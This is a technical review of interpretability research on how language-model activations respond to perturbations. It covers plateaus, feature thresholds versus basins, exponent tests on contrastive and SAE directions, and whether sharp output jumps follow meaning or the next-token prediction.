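| Explanation | Small random step | One feature compared with an equal blend of two | Straight path between two real activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear readouts only | Small effect, in proportion to the step | No general advantage | Steady change |
| Thresholds on features | No effect until a readout crosses | The single feature takes effect sooner | A step wherever a feature switches on or off |
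| Basins around real activations | No effect until the path leaves the basin | No advantage, unless the boundary follows features | A jump at the boundary |
| Return to a curved surface | Mostly removed | No advantage, unless features run along the surface | Steady change if the surface is continuous |

The jumps in GPT-2 are evidence against a single smooth surface. If later layers returned every point on the path to the nearest part of such a surface, the late-layer state should change gradually from one activation to the other. A jump would require the surface to have separate pieces or fold back on itself, and separate pieces are hard to distinguish from basins. Perturbing an activation toward that of a very similar text would be a better test. If the surface is continuous, this perturbation would move along it and should have an effect immediately, whereas with basins or thresholds it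 should have little effect at first.

The basin explanation also fits Lee and Heimersheim's finding that real and covariance-matched mixtures had nearly the same effect, since neither kind of mixture leads toward another activation's basin. This result is harder to explain with the threshold theory, which requires attributing it to the negative features in real mixtures, as Lee did.

Thresholds and basins are compatible. If every feature has a threshold, the points where no readout has crossed its threshold form a region around the activation, and that region is a basin. Its shape sets it apart. Each feature contributes a pair of flat walls perpendicular to its direction, so the shortest path to a wall runs along a feature direction. An equal blend of two perpendicular features points toward the corner where their walls meet, which is √2 times as far away (about 41 percent farther).

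Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim use this to separate feature-specific correction from a smoother response. If the response depends only on a quadratic function of the perturbation, the boundary is an ellipsoid. An ellipsoid in 768 dimensions has only 768 axes, so it can't be closer along each of 10,000 feature directions than along the blends between them. A boundary made of walls can be, for any number of features. Walls alone wouldn't prove superposition, since 768 perpendicular features with thresholds would also make a box. But there is no reason to expect a basin learned for general robustness to have walls at right angles to the directions for gender or the language of a text. In 2026 Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured the shape of the boundary along such directions.

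## Are concept directions special among activation-derived directions?

Lee and Heimersheim's results with mixtures made claims about features harder to support. Most differences between real activations affect a model more than isotropic noise does, so a candidate feature has to stand out from other such differences. In 2026, two studies compared contrastive directions, which are meant to isolate one concept, with differences between unrelated activations.

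### Pushing English toward Mandarin

In *Finding features in Transformers* (2026), a forum report on early results, Ferreira da Silva perturbed activations in Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B along contrastive directions for natural language (English to Mandarin), programming language (Python to Haskell) and gender (male to female). Each direction came from thirty matched prompts per class, such as "The sun rises in the" in English and in Mandarin. Ferreira da Silva rotated the last-token activations of ten new prompts from one class toward the other, at layer 2 in Gemma and Llama and layer 7 in Qwen, and measured the L2 distance at the second-to-last layer.

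One control was single real mixtures, each the difference between the activations of two random web texts. The other was the decoder directions of the ten SAE latents most active on the prompt. In every combination shown, the contrastive direction broke the plateau at a much smaller angle than either control. The SAE directions mostly behaved like the random ones, and using random latents, or latents active on the opposite class, made little difference. The gap between contrastive directions and the rest also appeared with straight perturbations, KL divergence, cosine distance and a perturbation at layer 8.

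In a later comment, Ferreira da Silva reported that the share of Mandarin tokens in Qwen's output under these perturbations peaked at about 80 percent near 20 degrees, roughly where the response curve also peaked. The output began to change at about the angle where the late-layer response first rose above zero. The L2 distance therefore tracked a change in behaviour in this case.

This is a stronger result than beating isotropic noise, but the comparison still favours the contrastive direction in one respect. The base activations all came from English prompts, and the direction from the English mean to the Mandarin mean removes what English prompts have in common. A mixture of two random web texts removes nothing in particular from the base. Some of the contrastive direction's advantage may therefore come from the erasure effect, acting on a whole class of prompts.

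Differences in gain could also explain an early break. Shafran and Geva measured extra capacity in contrastive directions, which by itself would make perturbations along them reach a threshold sooner. An early break could therefore mean that the model corrects errors everywhere except along features, or just that some directions have more gain than others.

### One direction against a blend of two

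In June 2026 Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim published a test that cancels out the gain of each direction. They measured the plateau-breaking angle for two candidate features and for blends of the two. If later layers have a separate threshold for each feature, a blend should need a larger angle, because only part of it counts toward either threshold.

Their base activations came from the last tokens of 30 five-token web texts, unrelated to the concepts, so the directions no longer erase a class that all the base activations share. They perturbed Gemma-2-9B at layer 2 and took the median response at the second-to-last layer. For each base activation x, they removed the part of both directions that lies along x and made the two directions perpendicular to each other. Call the results u₁ and u₂. A rotation by an angle θ toward the blend cos φ · u₁ + sin φ · u₂ then moves the activation by

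- ‖x‖ sin θ cos φ along u₁, and
- ‖x‖ sin θ sin φ along u₂.

The rotation also shortens the part along x, but that is perpendicular to both directions and doesn't enter the calculation.

They model the response to a perturbation v as

response = F( w₁|v · f₁|^p + w₂|v · f₂|^p + … )

where the f's are feature directions of length one, the w's set how sensitive the model is to each, and F is any increasing function. For a blend of two candidate features, they keep only those two terms. The response reaches its threshold when the sum in brackets reaches a fixed level. If u₁ alone breaks the plateau at the angle θ₁ and u₂ alone at θ₂, those two measurements fix the weights, and the boundary for all the blends is

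(sin θ cos φ / sin θ₁)^p + (sin θ sin φ / sin θ₂)^p = 1

This curve is a superellipse. If each direction is measured in units of its own threshold, the curve is a circle at p = 2 and becomes more like a square as p increases. Because of this rescaling, making one direction ten times as sensitive would not change p.

For an even blend of two directions with equal thresholds, φ is 45 degrees and the formula reduces to

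sin θ = 2^(1/2 − 1/p) · sin θ₁

At p = 2, the blend breaks the plateau at the same angle as the pure directions. The angle is about 6 percent larger at p = 2.4, about 12 percent larger at p = 3, and 41 percent larger if the thresholds are fully independent.

### Why a quadratic response can't favour many features

At p = 2 the sum in brackets is a quadratic form, vᵀAv, where A is a matrix built from the features and their weights. Write Q(d) for its value along a direction d. For any two perpendicular directions a and b of length one,

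Q((a + b)/√2) + Q((a − b)/√2) = Q(a) + Q(b)

A quadratic response can't be higher for two directions, a and b, than for both of their blends, a + b and a − b. If a and b each score 1 and a + b scores only 0.8, then a − b has to score 1.2.

A quadratic response (p = 2) also can't single out more directions than the space has dimensions, because its boundary is an ellipsoid with one axis per dimension. If two axes are equally sensitive, neither stands out, because every direction in the plane they span is just as sensitive. If one axis is more sensitive than all the others, it is the only local peak, because turning from any other axis toward it increases sensitivity. Superposition requires many more features than dimensions, so a model can treat each feature as special only if its response has p above 2.

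Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested 33 contrastive directions in a residual stream of 3,584 dimensions. An exponent above 2 for these directions would show that the response isn't quadratic, but it wouldn't show that the model has more privileged directions than dimensions.

The test also leaves out the blend a − b, because the mixing angle φ runs only a quarter turn from u₁ to u₂, which covers a + b. In a linear model, a + b can produce a weak response if the two directions cause partly opposite changes in the late-layer state. A cosine of −0.11 between those changes would be enough to mimic p = 2.4. This would explain the results below only if the cosine tended to be negative for contrastive pairs and averaged about zero for the controls. I can't see why it would, since it is arbitrary whether a gender direction points from male to female or the other way. Measuring a − b as well would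 settle the question.

### Six kinds of direction

The 33 contrastive directions cover 14 concepts such as gender, wealth, tense, honesty and refusal, plus 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages. Of the 528 possible pairs, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim kept the 318 with a cosine below 0.1, because making two similar directions perpendicular would distort them.

They checked that blends of these directions have a meaningful effect on the model's output. Given the opening "The other day I met someone who", Gemma wrote about a man too poor to buy food when they rotated its activations toward poverty, and about a woman's earrings when they rotated them toward the feminine end of gender. When they rotated toward a blend of the two, it wrote about a homeless woman with no money.

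*Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (Mack and Turner, 2024) introduces MELBO, another method for finding candidate directions, which doesn't need labelled prompts. It adds a vector of fixed length at an early layer and adjusts the vector to change a later layer's activations as much as possible. Different random starts lead to different vectors. In most of Mack and Turner's examples, learned vectors of some intermediate length produced varied but fluent text, whereas random vectors of the same length usually only rephrased the original continuation. They reason that if a direction has an abnormally large effect for its length, the model's later computations must use it.

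The table gives the exponents in Gemma-2-9B. For the last column, I converted the mean exponent into the extra distance for an even blend.

| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p | Extra distance for an even blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 | 6.2% |
| SAE decoder (33 most active latents) | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 | 3.3% |
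| Random-difference | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 | 0.8% |
| Principal component | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 | 0.5% |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 | 0.5% |

The contrastive and SAE directions show a clearly larger effect than the controls, but it is small in absolute terms. If two contrastive directions each break the plateau at 20 degrees, an even blend of them breaks it at about 21.3 degrees, which is much closer to a quadratic response than to independent thresholds. The fitted curves typically miss the measured points by less than 2 percent of the distance, so a 6 percent bulge is visible in a single pair, but a 1 percent bulge would be meaningful only as an average over pairs.

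The MELBO result is the weakest of the three. Its interval nearly reaches 2, and the way the method selects directions pushes the exponent up. MELBO looks for local peaks of the response, and unless the response is purely quadratic, a blend of two peaks will tend to respond less than the peaks themselves, regardless of what caused them. The directions may also be mostly linear in origin. *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, also from 2026, reports that the high-gain directions of the Jacobian between two layers steer a model about as well as MELBO vectors when judged by logits, though MELBO does modestly better in sampled text. High gain alone would give an exponent of 2.

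Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then rotated 40 of the contrastive pairs step by step toward random directions. The median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0. The table already gave both endpoints, so the new result is that the exponent didn't rise anywhere in between, though a random rotation in thousands of dimensions is very unlikely to move toward a better feature direction nearby.

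The contrastive result holds up well when the set-up changes. The mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 in five other models (Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B). It also stayed in that range with straight perturbations, and in Gemma with changes to the perturbed layer (5, 10 and 20), the layer of measurement, the response measure, the threshold, the token position and the source of the base texts, which included Chinese Wikipedia and code. These checks cover only the contrastive directions, and the SAE latents come from Gemma alone, so the gap between candidates and controls is best established in that model.

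### A network with known features

Nobody knows Gemma's true features, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also ran the test on a small network whose features they knew. They took the design from Vaintrob's *A tale of three theories* (2026), which studies how a network removes noise from its inputs when it has fewer neurons than features. The input is a long list of zeros with two or three ones, plus a little random noise, and the network has to return the list without the noise. Since the hidden layer is narrower than the list, it has to hold the features in superposition. Its activation function is the cube of tanh, which is flat around zero and so suppresses small inputs.

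Vaintrob trained his networks, whereas Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fixed the encoder's weights at random values of 0, 1 and −1 and fitted only two scale factors. With 1,024 neurons and 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 features, the true feature directions gave exponents of 3 to 3.4, with the highest at 16 features per neuron. The exponent fell toward 2 as they rotated the directions away from the true features. At a cosine of about 0.8, or 37 degrees off, it was already 2.3 to 2.6.

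They conclude that the exponents in language models are probably lower bounds. If a contrastive direction is 37 degrees away from the feature it is meant to capture, the true exponent could be above 3 when the measured one is 2.3. Contrastive directions are plausibly misaligned. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) describes them as entangled, with several concepts in a single direction. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, used synthetic data with superposition and found that the estimated direction is closer to the true one when the two classes are better separated. An easy check on the lower-bound argument would be to test whether concepts whose prompts separate cleanly have higher exponents than concepts whose prompts overlap, as they should if misalignment is holding the exponents down.

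I think the toy network shows only that the test can detect error correction that has been built in, not that training produces it. The cubed activation strongly favours a perturbation concentrated on one feature, so some of the high exponent comes from that choice of activation. In the 8,192-feature network, the plateau broke only when the added feature was more than four times as strong as a feature that is really present. The perturbations were also applied to the input, where every feature has its own dimension and superposition has not yet begun, whereas the perturbed vector in a language model is thought to hold features in superposition already. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim themselves put little weight on the specific values.

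The exponent fitted to pairs of features in this network does not extrapolate well to random directions. In the 8,192-feature version, single features broke the plateau at a distance of 4.1 to 4.3, an even blend of two at 4.70, and a random direction at 5.93. The fitted exponent for the even blend was 2.91. If the same formula held for all 8,192 features at once, with equal weights, a random direction would break the plateau at about 3.5 times the distance of a single feature, but the measured ratio was 1.4.

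This is probably because each neuron adds up many features before applying its threshold. A push along one feature reaches about 100 of the 1,024 neurons at full strength. A random push of the same length reaches all of them at about a third of that strength. This disadvantage is much smaller than if its length were split over 8,192 separate thresholds. So we can infer little from an exponent measured on pairs about perturbations that mix hundreds of features, such as the difference between two ordinary activations.

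### Is the random-difference control strict enough?

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call the random-difference directions their most stringent control, because they differ from contrastive directions only in lacking a shared concept. Both are averages of about 30 differences between real activations. Averaging matched pairs keeps their consistent difference and cancels the rest. Unrelated pairs have no consistent difference, and by the central limit theorem the average of many independent differences approaches a normally distributed direction with the covariance of real activations. The control is therefore close to a covariance-matched mixture.

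Such a direction should give an exponent of about 2 even in a model with strong error correction. Suppose that two directions each contain small, normally distributed amounts of thousands of features. A blend of them with the same spread is a third direction of the same kind, so it should break the plateau at about the same point as the other two. The same is true of isotropic directions. These controls show that the procedure doesn't produce exponents above 2 for every direction, but they can't show that a direction must represent a concept to produce one.

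Principal components are a better control in this respect, since they aren't random draws. Their exponent of 2.03 is evidence that a direction doesn't become privileged just because activations vary a lot along it.

A single difference between two real activations may behave quite differently from an average of 30. By the earlier estimate for GPT-2, a single difference has a projection of about 0.5 on each of its two strongest latents. Averaging 30 such differences and rescaling to length one would cut those projections to about 0.09, so those latents would no longer dominate.

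If we split four unrelated texts into two pairs and computed one activation difference from each pair, the two differences would mostly have different dominant features. The response model therefore predicts an exponent above 2 for them, even though neither represents a chosen concept.

For the same reason, the exponent cannot show that a concept such as "wealth" is a single feature of the model. Suppose that the wealth direction is an equal bundle of ten features and the gender direction is a bundle of ten others. Each feature then gets only 1/√10 of the push, both in the pure directions and in their blends, so the factor cancels when each direction is measured in units of its own threshold. The exponent is therefore the same as for two single features. A value above 2 suggests only that the two directions depend on different, fairly small sets of features.

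The forum report used single differences as its control, and contrastive directions still broke the plateau much sooner. But it measured the plateau's length, not its shape, so gain and erasure could have contributed to the difference. Neither study reports the exponent for single differences, which would show whether concept directions are special or whether any direction with a few strong features has the same effect.

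### When the control contains the concept

A control can also be too similar to the direction it is supposed to test. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) studied a contrastive direction that makes Qwen3-14B less likely to agree with a user's mistakes. It scaled every direction to cause the same KL divergence on neutral prompts, about 0.1, and compared their effects on this behaviour. The scaling controls for each direction's overall effect on the model's outputs, so the comparison tests whether a direction affects the intended behaviour in particular.

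The contrastive direction moved the behaviour score by 4.23. None of 320 isotropic directions moved it as far, and neither did any of 320 directions from the space of the top eight principal components. In a third control, Luo and colleagues kept the matched pairs but randomly flipped the sign of each pair's difference before averaging. Four of those 320 directions moved the score further than the contrastive direction did, so it failed the comparison at the strict significance level they had fixed in advance.

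All four had a cosine of at least 0.80 with the contrastive direction. Flipping the signs cancels the concept on average over many draws, but any one draw usually has some left over, and rescaling to length one magnifies it. The typical cosine between a flipped average and the true one is roughly

A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where dᵢ is the difference for pair i, u is the contrastive direction and rms is the root mean square over pairs. The number of pairs doesn't appear, because averaging more of them shrinks the leftover concept and everything else at the same rate. In this case A was 0.61, and a quarter of the flipped directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the contrastive one.

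The random-difference control avoids this problem because its pairs never differed in the concept. It has the opposite weakness of being dense and nearly normal. A good control would contain a few strong features, as a contrastive direction does, but not the concept.

Directions for language did better. Luo and colleagues found that an English-to-French direction beat all three kinds of control, including a balanced version of the sign-flipping control, in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A direction for less toxic text passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. All of these passes disappear if we allow for a slight violation of the assumption that each pair's sign is equally likely to be positive or negative. Still, language is the concept for which two separate groups, using different measures, found a contrastive direction that stands out from other activation-derived directions. It is also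 one of the easiest concepts to isolate, because translation changes nearly every token but preserves the meaning.

### Sensitive without being privileged, and the reverse

SAE directions looked ordinary in the forum report and privileged in the June paper. These results are compatible because the forum report measured how far one has to move along a single SAE direction to break the plateau, while the June paper's exponent p measures how much further one has to move along a blend of two. Suppose two latents and a random direction all break the plateau at 50 degrees. At p = 2.28, a blend of the two latents breaks it at about 53 degrees. The model is then as sensitive to the random direction as to either latent, but less sensitive to the blend.

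This partly conflicts with the theory of error correction. If later layers suppress everything except features, a blend of two features should still get through more easily than a random direction, but in this example it gets through less easily. The random directions in the forum report were single differences between real activations, which may contain strong features of their own, so the conflict may be smaller than it looks. The choice of SAE also matters. Lee and Heimersheim found that directions from sparser SAEs have more influence on GPT-2's output, and the exponent for SAE latents comes from one SAE at one layer.

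Only contrastive directions convincingly pass both tests, since they broke the plateau early and had the highest exponents. MELBO directions are designed to be sensitive, so only their exponent is informative.

### Searching for features with the exponent

Measuring the exponent p requires no labelled data, only two directions and ordinary text to perturb, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim hoped to find features by searching for directions that maximize p. In preliminary experiments, the search found directions with high exponents, but they didn't otherwise behave like features. The researchers now think that an exponent above 2 is necessary for a feature but not sufficient.

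A later experiment on the J-lens casts some doubt on "necessary" too. The J-lens is a method from Anthropic's 2026 work on what it calls a global workspace in language models. It averages the Jacobian from one layer to a later one and reads out the tokens "an activation is poised to be verbalized as", according to the documentation in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*. This gives each token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* replicated core results of the method in Qwen3.6-27B, and argues that a model solving a problem in several steps should store the intermediate results as directions of roughly this kind.

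Ferreira da Silva reports testing 100 pairs of J-lens directions for Chinese words at layer 36 of the same 64-layer model. These directions did not test as privileged, but contrastive directions in that model did. English words were harder to test because only one pair had a cosine below 0.1. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the result as a reason to trust the J-lens less. Because the J-lens seems to work well otherwise, they also took it as a reason to trust their own test less.

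Under the bundle argument, both methods could be right. If the directions for different words combine many of the same features in different proportions, blends of these directions look much like the directions themselves, and the exponent falls toward 2 even if later layers use every direction. The test would then miss directions that the model uses but that aren't made of a few separate features.

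## Do the sharp changes mark boundaries of meaning?

When researchers move an activation from its value in one text to its value in another, the output often changes in a single jump. In GPT-2 small, this jump falls near the middle of the path on average. The evidence links these jumps more closely to the last token of the text and to the next-token prediction than to meaning. Janiak and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the jumps are boundaries between stable regions, large areas of activation space in which a model's output hardly changes. They also suggested that the regions follow differences in meaning. If they did, researchers could map a model's concepts by looking for jumps.

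### Stable regions in OLMo and Qwen2

Janiak and colleagues measured the late-layer distance at 50 evenly spaced points on the straight path from text A's activation to text B's after the first layer. They plotted it relative to its value at the end of the path, so every curve ends at 1. They began with six hand-picked pairs of prompts in Qwen2-0.5B. The prompts in each pair differ only in the last token, and the paper lists the model's top predictions for the dissimilar pairs:

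| Pair | Shared text | Last token | Top prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissimilar 1 | The house at the end of the street was | very / in | quiet / a |
| Dissimilar 2 | He suddenly looked at his watch and realized he | was / had | late / been |
| Dissimilar 3 | And then she picked up the phone to call | her / him | mom / full stop |
| Similar 1 | She opened the dusty book and a cloud of | mist / dust | – |
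| Similar 2 | In the quiet library, students flipped through pages | of / in | – |
| Similar 3 | The hiker reached the peak and admired the | breathtaking / spectacular | – |

The curves for dissimilar pairs were flat at both ends with a sharp jump in between, while those for similar pairs were nearly straight lines. Janiak and colleagues concluded that dissimilar prompts lie in different stable regions and that similar prompts probably share one. *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024), a workshop version of the work, says more cautiously that the regions "may correspond to semantic distinctions" and calls the experiments preliminary.

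A larger test used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. The median curve was sharper in larger models, both in OLMo (1 and 7 billion parameters) and in Qwen2 (0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion). It also sharpened as the OLMo models trained, though the smaller one levelled off earlier. Before training, with random weights, the curves were nearly straight.

The training result is easier to interpret than the size result because the number of layers stays the same during training. OLMo-7B has 32 layers and OLMo-1B has 16, and extra layers sharpen a jump, so depth could explain some of the effect of size.

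Janiak and colleagues also measured the steepest slope of each curve separately, because a median can hide the shape of individual curves, and these slopes rose too. They could rise because existing boundaries get sharper or because new ones form between texts that used to share a region. To investigate, the researchers took flat slices through OLMo-7B's activation space, each containing three real activations, and coloured every point by how similar its output was to the output at each of the three. Early in training, the slices were smooth colour gradients. Later they had solid patches with increasingly sharp edges, and in a few slices a patch seemed to split in two, so both explanations may be right.

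### How the layers build up a jump

In October 2025, Shinkle and Heimersheim looked for the parts of GPT-2 Large that produce the plateaus. They also used pairs of texts, A and B, that differ only in the last token. At each step along the path, they divided the late-layer state's distance from A's state by the sum of its distances from the states of A and B.

Shinkle and Heimersheim found that each further layer sharpens the plateaus, and that early layers do so more strongly than late ones. To find which component is responsible for the plateaus, they replaced the output of the attention blocks with its average over the whole path, so that it no longer varied with the perturbation. The plateaus largely remained. When they did the same to the MLP blocks, the plateaus disappeared.

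Attention could in principle have produced plateaus, because it weights positions with a softmax, and once one score is far above or below the others, changing it further has almost no effect. But Shinkle and Heimersheim perturbed only the last position, and attention might matter more when researchers perturb every position, as Lee and Heimersheim did.

*Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa, 2026) suggests a similar division of roles in Pythia-410M, where attention reorganizes information across the text and MLPs then refine and stabilize the state at each position. Switching off attention from a given layer onward generally changed the predictions less when that layer was later in the model. This fits the GPT-2 result, though the paper doesn't test plateaus directly.

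The sharp changes don't seem to require normalization either. Shinkle and Heimersheim repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-2 Large that other researchers had fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, the model's normalization step. The curves were almost identical. LayerNorm may still contribute in the ordinary model, since the activation gets shorter near the jump. The MLPs in the fine-tuned version had also learned most of their behavior before LayerNorm was removed.

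The overall size of the MLPs' Jacobians, measured as the square root of the sum of squared entries, spikes at the jump. This measure includes sensitivity in directions the path never takes, but the spike is still good evidence that the gain changes along the path, which the linear account leaves out.

The gain in any one layer need not change much. Suppose each layer takes a state that is a fraction t of the way from A to B and moves it to 3t² − 2t³. This curve is flat at the ends and steepest in the middle, where its slope is only 1.5. A state that starts 40 percent of the way to B is at 35 percent after one layer, and at 28, 20, 10 and 3 percent after the next four. After five layers, the slope at the midpoint is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. Many weak pulls toward A or B can therefore add up to a sharp jump at the end of the network, even if no single layer has a sharp boundary between them.

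An older way of dividing up activation space is into polytopes. In a network whose neurons are simple on–off switches such as ReLUs, a polytope is a region where no neuron switches, so the network is exactly linear within it. Janiak and colleagues argue that stable regions are much larger than polytopes. They counted the MLP gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B that had opposite signs at the two ends of a path, and typically found hundreds or thousands for a single jump.

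But this count doesn't show where on the path the gates switched. Shinkle and Heimersheim measured this in GPT-2 Large and found that neurons switched more densely at the jump than elsewhere, even after adjusting for the larger steps activations take there. If Qwen2 behaves the same way, many of the switches happen at the boundary, and the flat stretches contain fewer polytopes than the total suggests.

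### What the endpoint guarantees

If prompts A and B differ only in their last token, replacing A's last activation with B's reproduces the ordinary run on B, so the output curve along the path from A to B has to end at B's output. If every real activation also has a plateau around it, the curve is flat at both ends, and the whole difference between the outputs has to appear in the middle. The jump then follows from the two plateaus and the different endpoints, and is not separate evidence that the model has a boundary there.

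No text determines the output at the end of a path toward a random activation, so part of the contrast between real and random targets comes from the experiment's design. Suppose an experimenter records when the late-layer distance passes 20, and the outputs of two texts are 60 apart. The distance must pass 20 somewhere on the path between the texts, but on a path toward a random activation it might do so much later or not at all. Real targets could then seem to take effect sooner even if the model were no more sensitive to their directions than to random ones.

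With unrelated texts, the path toward the real activation may not end on a plateau. At the end of the path, the patched run combines text A's earlier context with text B's last activation. After one layer, this is roughly text A with its final token swapped for B's. The model can probably handle this hybrid better than a random vector, but the built-in effect should be weaker for the 1,000 random pairs and for GPT-2 small than for the hand-picked prompts. A fairer comparison would use only real and random paths that end with the same total change in the output.

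### Meaning, prediction or the last token?

The claim that sharp changes mark boundaries of meaning relies on the contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts, which is hard to interpret because each curve is divided by its final distance. Every curve therefore ends at 1, whether the two outputs differ a little or a lot. If two activations are close together, a linear model predicts a nearly straight curve with or without stable regions. Janiak and colleagues took a straight curve as a sign of a shared region when the prompts were similar, and of no regions at all when the model was untrained. The undivided distances would help, since two prompts in the same stable region should have nearly the same output.

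Some of the pairs are also odd examples of similar and different meaning. "Call her" and "call him" differ in meaning only by one person's gender, but they count as dissimilar. Their larger difference is grammatical, because "her" can introduce a noun, as in "call her mom", and "him" can't. "Pages of" and "pages in" count as similar, though one might expect different words to follow them. That pair seems to count against the idea that jumps follow the next-token prediction, unless Qwen2 predicts much the same words after both.

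The most telling evidence is an analysis that Janiak and colleagues offer in support of the semantic reading. They sorted random pairs in Qwen2-0.5B by their steepest slope, which is 1 for a perfectly straight curve. Pairs with a slope below 1.2 consistently ended in the same token, and pairs above 10 ended in different tokens. The texts in the low-slope pairs often have nothing else in common. In one pair, a passage about someone striking up a tune and a passage about a furniture sale both end in "the".

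We should expect this from patching so early. After one layer, the activation at the last position still mostly reflects the last token, and most of the information about the rest of the text is at earlier positions, which the patch doesn't change. Two texts that end in "the" therefore have similar activations at the last position, whatever they are about. Of the 20 high-slope pairs in the paper, 13 pair a text that ends in a line break with one that doesn't, which is mostly a difference in layout.

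Two other results fit the idea that the jump is a change of prediction. For the dissimilar pairs, Janiak and colleagues found that the difference between the logits of the two top predictions jumped in much the same way as the late-layer distance. They also found that the contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was smaller in larger Qwen2 models, and suggest this is because more capable models predict more precisely even for very similar prompts. That explanation makes sense if boundaries follow predictions, whereas a better model should presumably keep near-synonyms together if boundaries followed meaning.

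*How does training shape the Riemannian geometry of neural network representations?* (2023) reports that the layers of a small network trained to separate points on either side of a wavy line stretch the space near the line, and stretch it least in the parts of each class far from the line. Shinkle and Heimersheim draw a parallel with such classifiers and think plateau boundaries may likewise correspond to semantic categories. But a classifier's classes are the outputs it learned to give, and the closest equivalent for a language model is the next token.

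Measuring at the last layer also favours differences in next-token predictions over other differences in meaning. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from simple random processes. In one process, different histories can lead to the same prediction about the next token but different expectations about later tokens. The last layer did not preserve these distinctions, but the activations of all layers together did. Distances between the combined activations matched differences in expectations about the future closely (R² = 0.95) and differences in next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). An experiment that measures only the last layer could therefore miss a boundary of meaning that doesn't affect the next-token prediction.

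Written form can create a boundary too. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) found that, in six models, activations for numbers on either side of 10 or 100 were further apart than the size of the numbers would predict. It found no comparable effect at about 22 °C, where "cold" becomes "hot". The Llama, Mistral and Phi models had the boundary at 10 but couldn't reliably report whether a number had more than one digit. The paper measured distances between activations, not jumps in the output, but its results show that a model can separate inputs by their form without being able to name the category.

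### Other paths and other boundaries

The location of a boundary can depend on the question the model is asked. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) mixed the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas" and used the mixture in several questions to Llama 3 8B. When asked whether they were red, the model shifted smoothly from yes to no as the mixture moved from apples to bananas. When asked whether they were fruit, it answered yes throughout. When it was asked for their most common colour, "green" appeared between the two ends. It therefore makes little sense to ask where the boundary between apples and bananas lies without specifying the question.

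The path between two activations also affects how the output changes. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the layer-28 activations for each answer and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. Along the curve from one day to another, probability moved through the days in order, while along a straight line it jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Both paths had the same endpoints, so the jumps came from crossing the space inside the curve.

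The geometry of a circle shows why. If the seven days are equally spaced around a circle, the stretch from Tuesday to Wednesday is a third of the arc from Monday to Thursday, but it is the nearest part of the circle for only 11 percent of a straight line between those two days. If later layers pull each point toward the nearest part of the circle, the output will seem to skip the days in between. Researchers have no such curve to follow after the first layer, and they don't know whether a curved surface also explains the jumps there.

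A single line also can't show how large a region is or what shape it has. In GPT-2 small, the average blowup distance is 20.6 units toward real targets and 26.2 toward random ones. Two balls with those radii in the model's 768 dimensions would differ in volume by a factor of about 10⁸⁰. The coloured slices add a second dimension, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured the edge of a plateau along blends of two directions, but both methods leave nearly all the other dimensions unexplored. Nishikawa and colleagues also point out that a region of stable output depends on how one measures the change in output and how much change one tolerates, so it isn't a fixed object in the model.

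Differences in method may explain why two papers disagree about whether Gemma has plateaus. Janiak and colleagues report similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma, for which they give no data. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B. They rotated activations toward chosen directions instead of moving them in a straight line from one text's activations to another's, and the earlier team may have used a different Gemma model.

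### How to separate meaning from the next token

A clean test needs pairs of texts in which meaning and prediction come apart. The texts in each pair should share everything but the last token, so that the path ends exactly at the second text's output. For example:

- "She has always been fond" and "She has always been partial" mean nearly the same, but the first calls for "of" and the second for "to".
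- "She has always been afraid of dogs" and "She has always been afraid of heights" differ in meaning, but a full stop can follow either.

The experimenter would have to check the predictions in each model and choose pairs whose activations are about equally far apart. The second pair would also require looking beyond the next token. The experimenter could leave the altered activation in place and ask the model follow-up questions, such as what she fears and whether it could bite her. If the model has a single boundary between dogs and heights, the answers should all change at the same point on the path.

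| Measurement | If jumps follow the next token | If jumps follow meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Fond" to "partial", late-layer distance | A jump | A small or steady change |
| "Dogs" to "heights", next-token prediction | Little change | Little change |
| "Dogs" to "heights", answers to follow-up questions | Each answer changes at its own point | All answers change at the same point |

Recording where the top prediction changes would also help. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) divides hidden states into regions by their highest-scoring token, with a boundary wherever two tokens tie for first place. The top prediction can change without a jump. If the difference between two logits climbs steadily from −5 to 5, the change comes halfway. A jump can also leave the top prediction the same, as when one token's probability goes from 60 to 95 percent. Experimenters should therefore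 compare where the tie occurs with where the change is steepest. Janiak and colleagues rescaled each logit curve to run from 0 to 1, so their curves can't show the tie.

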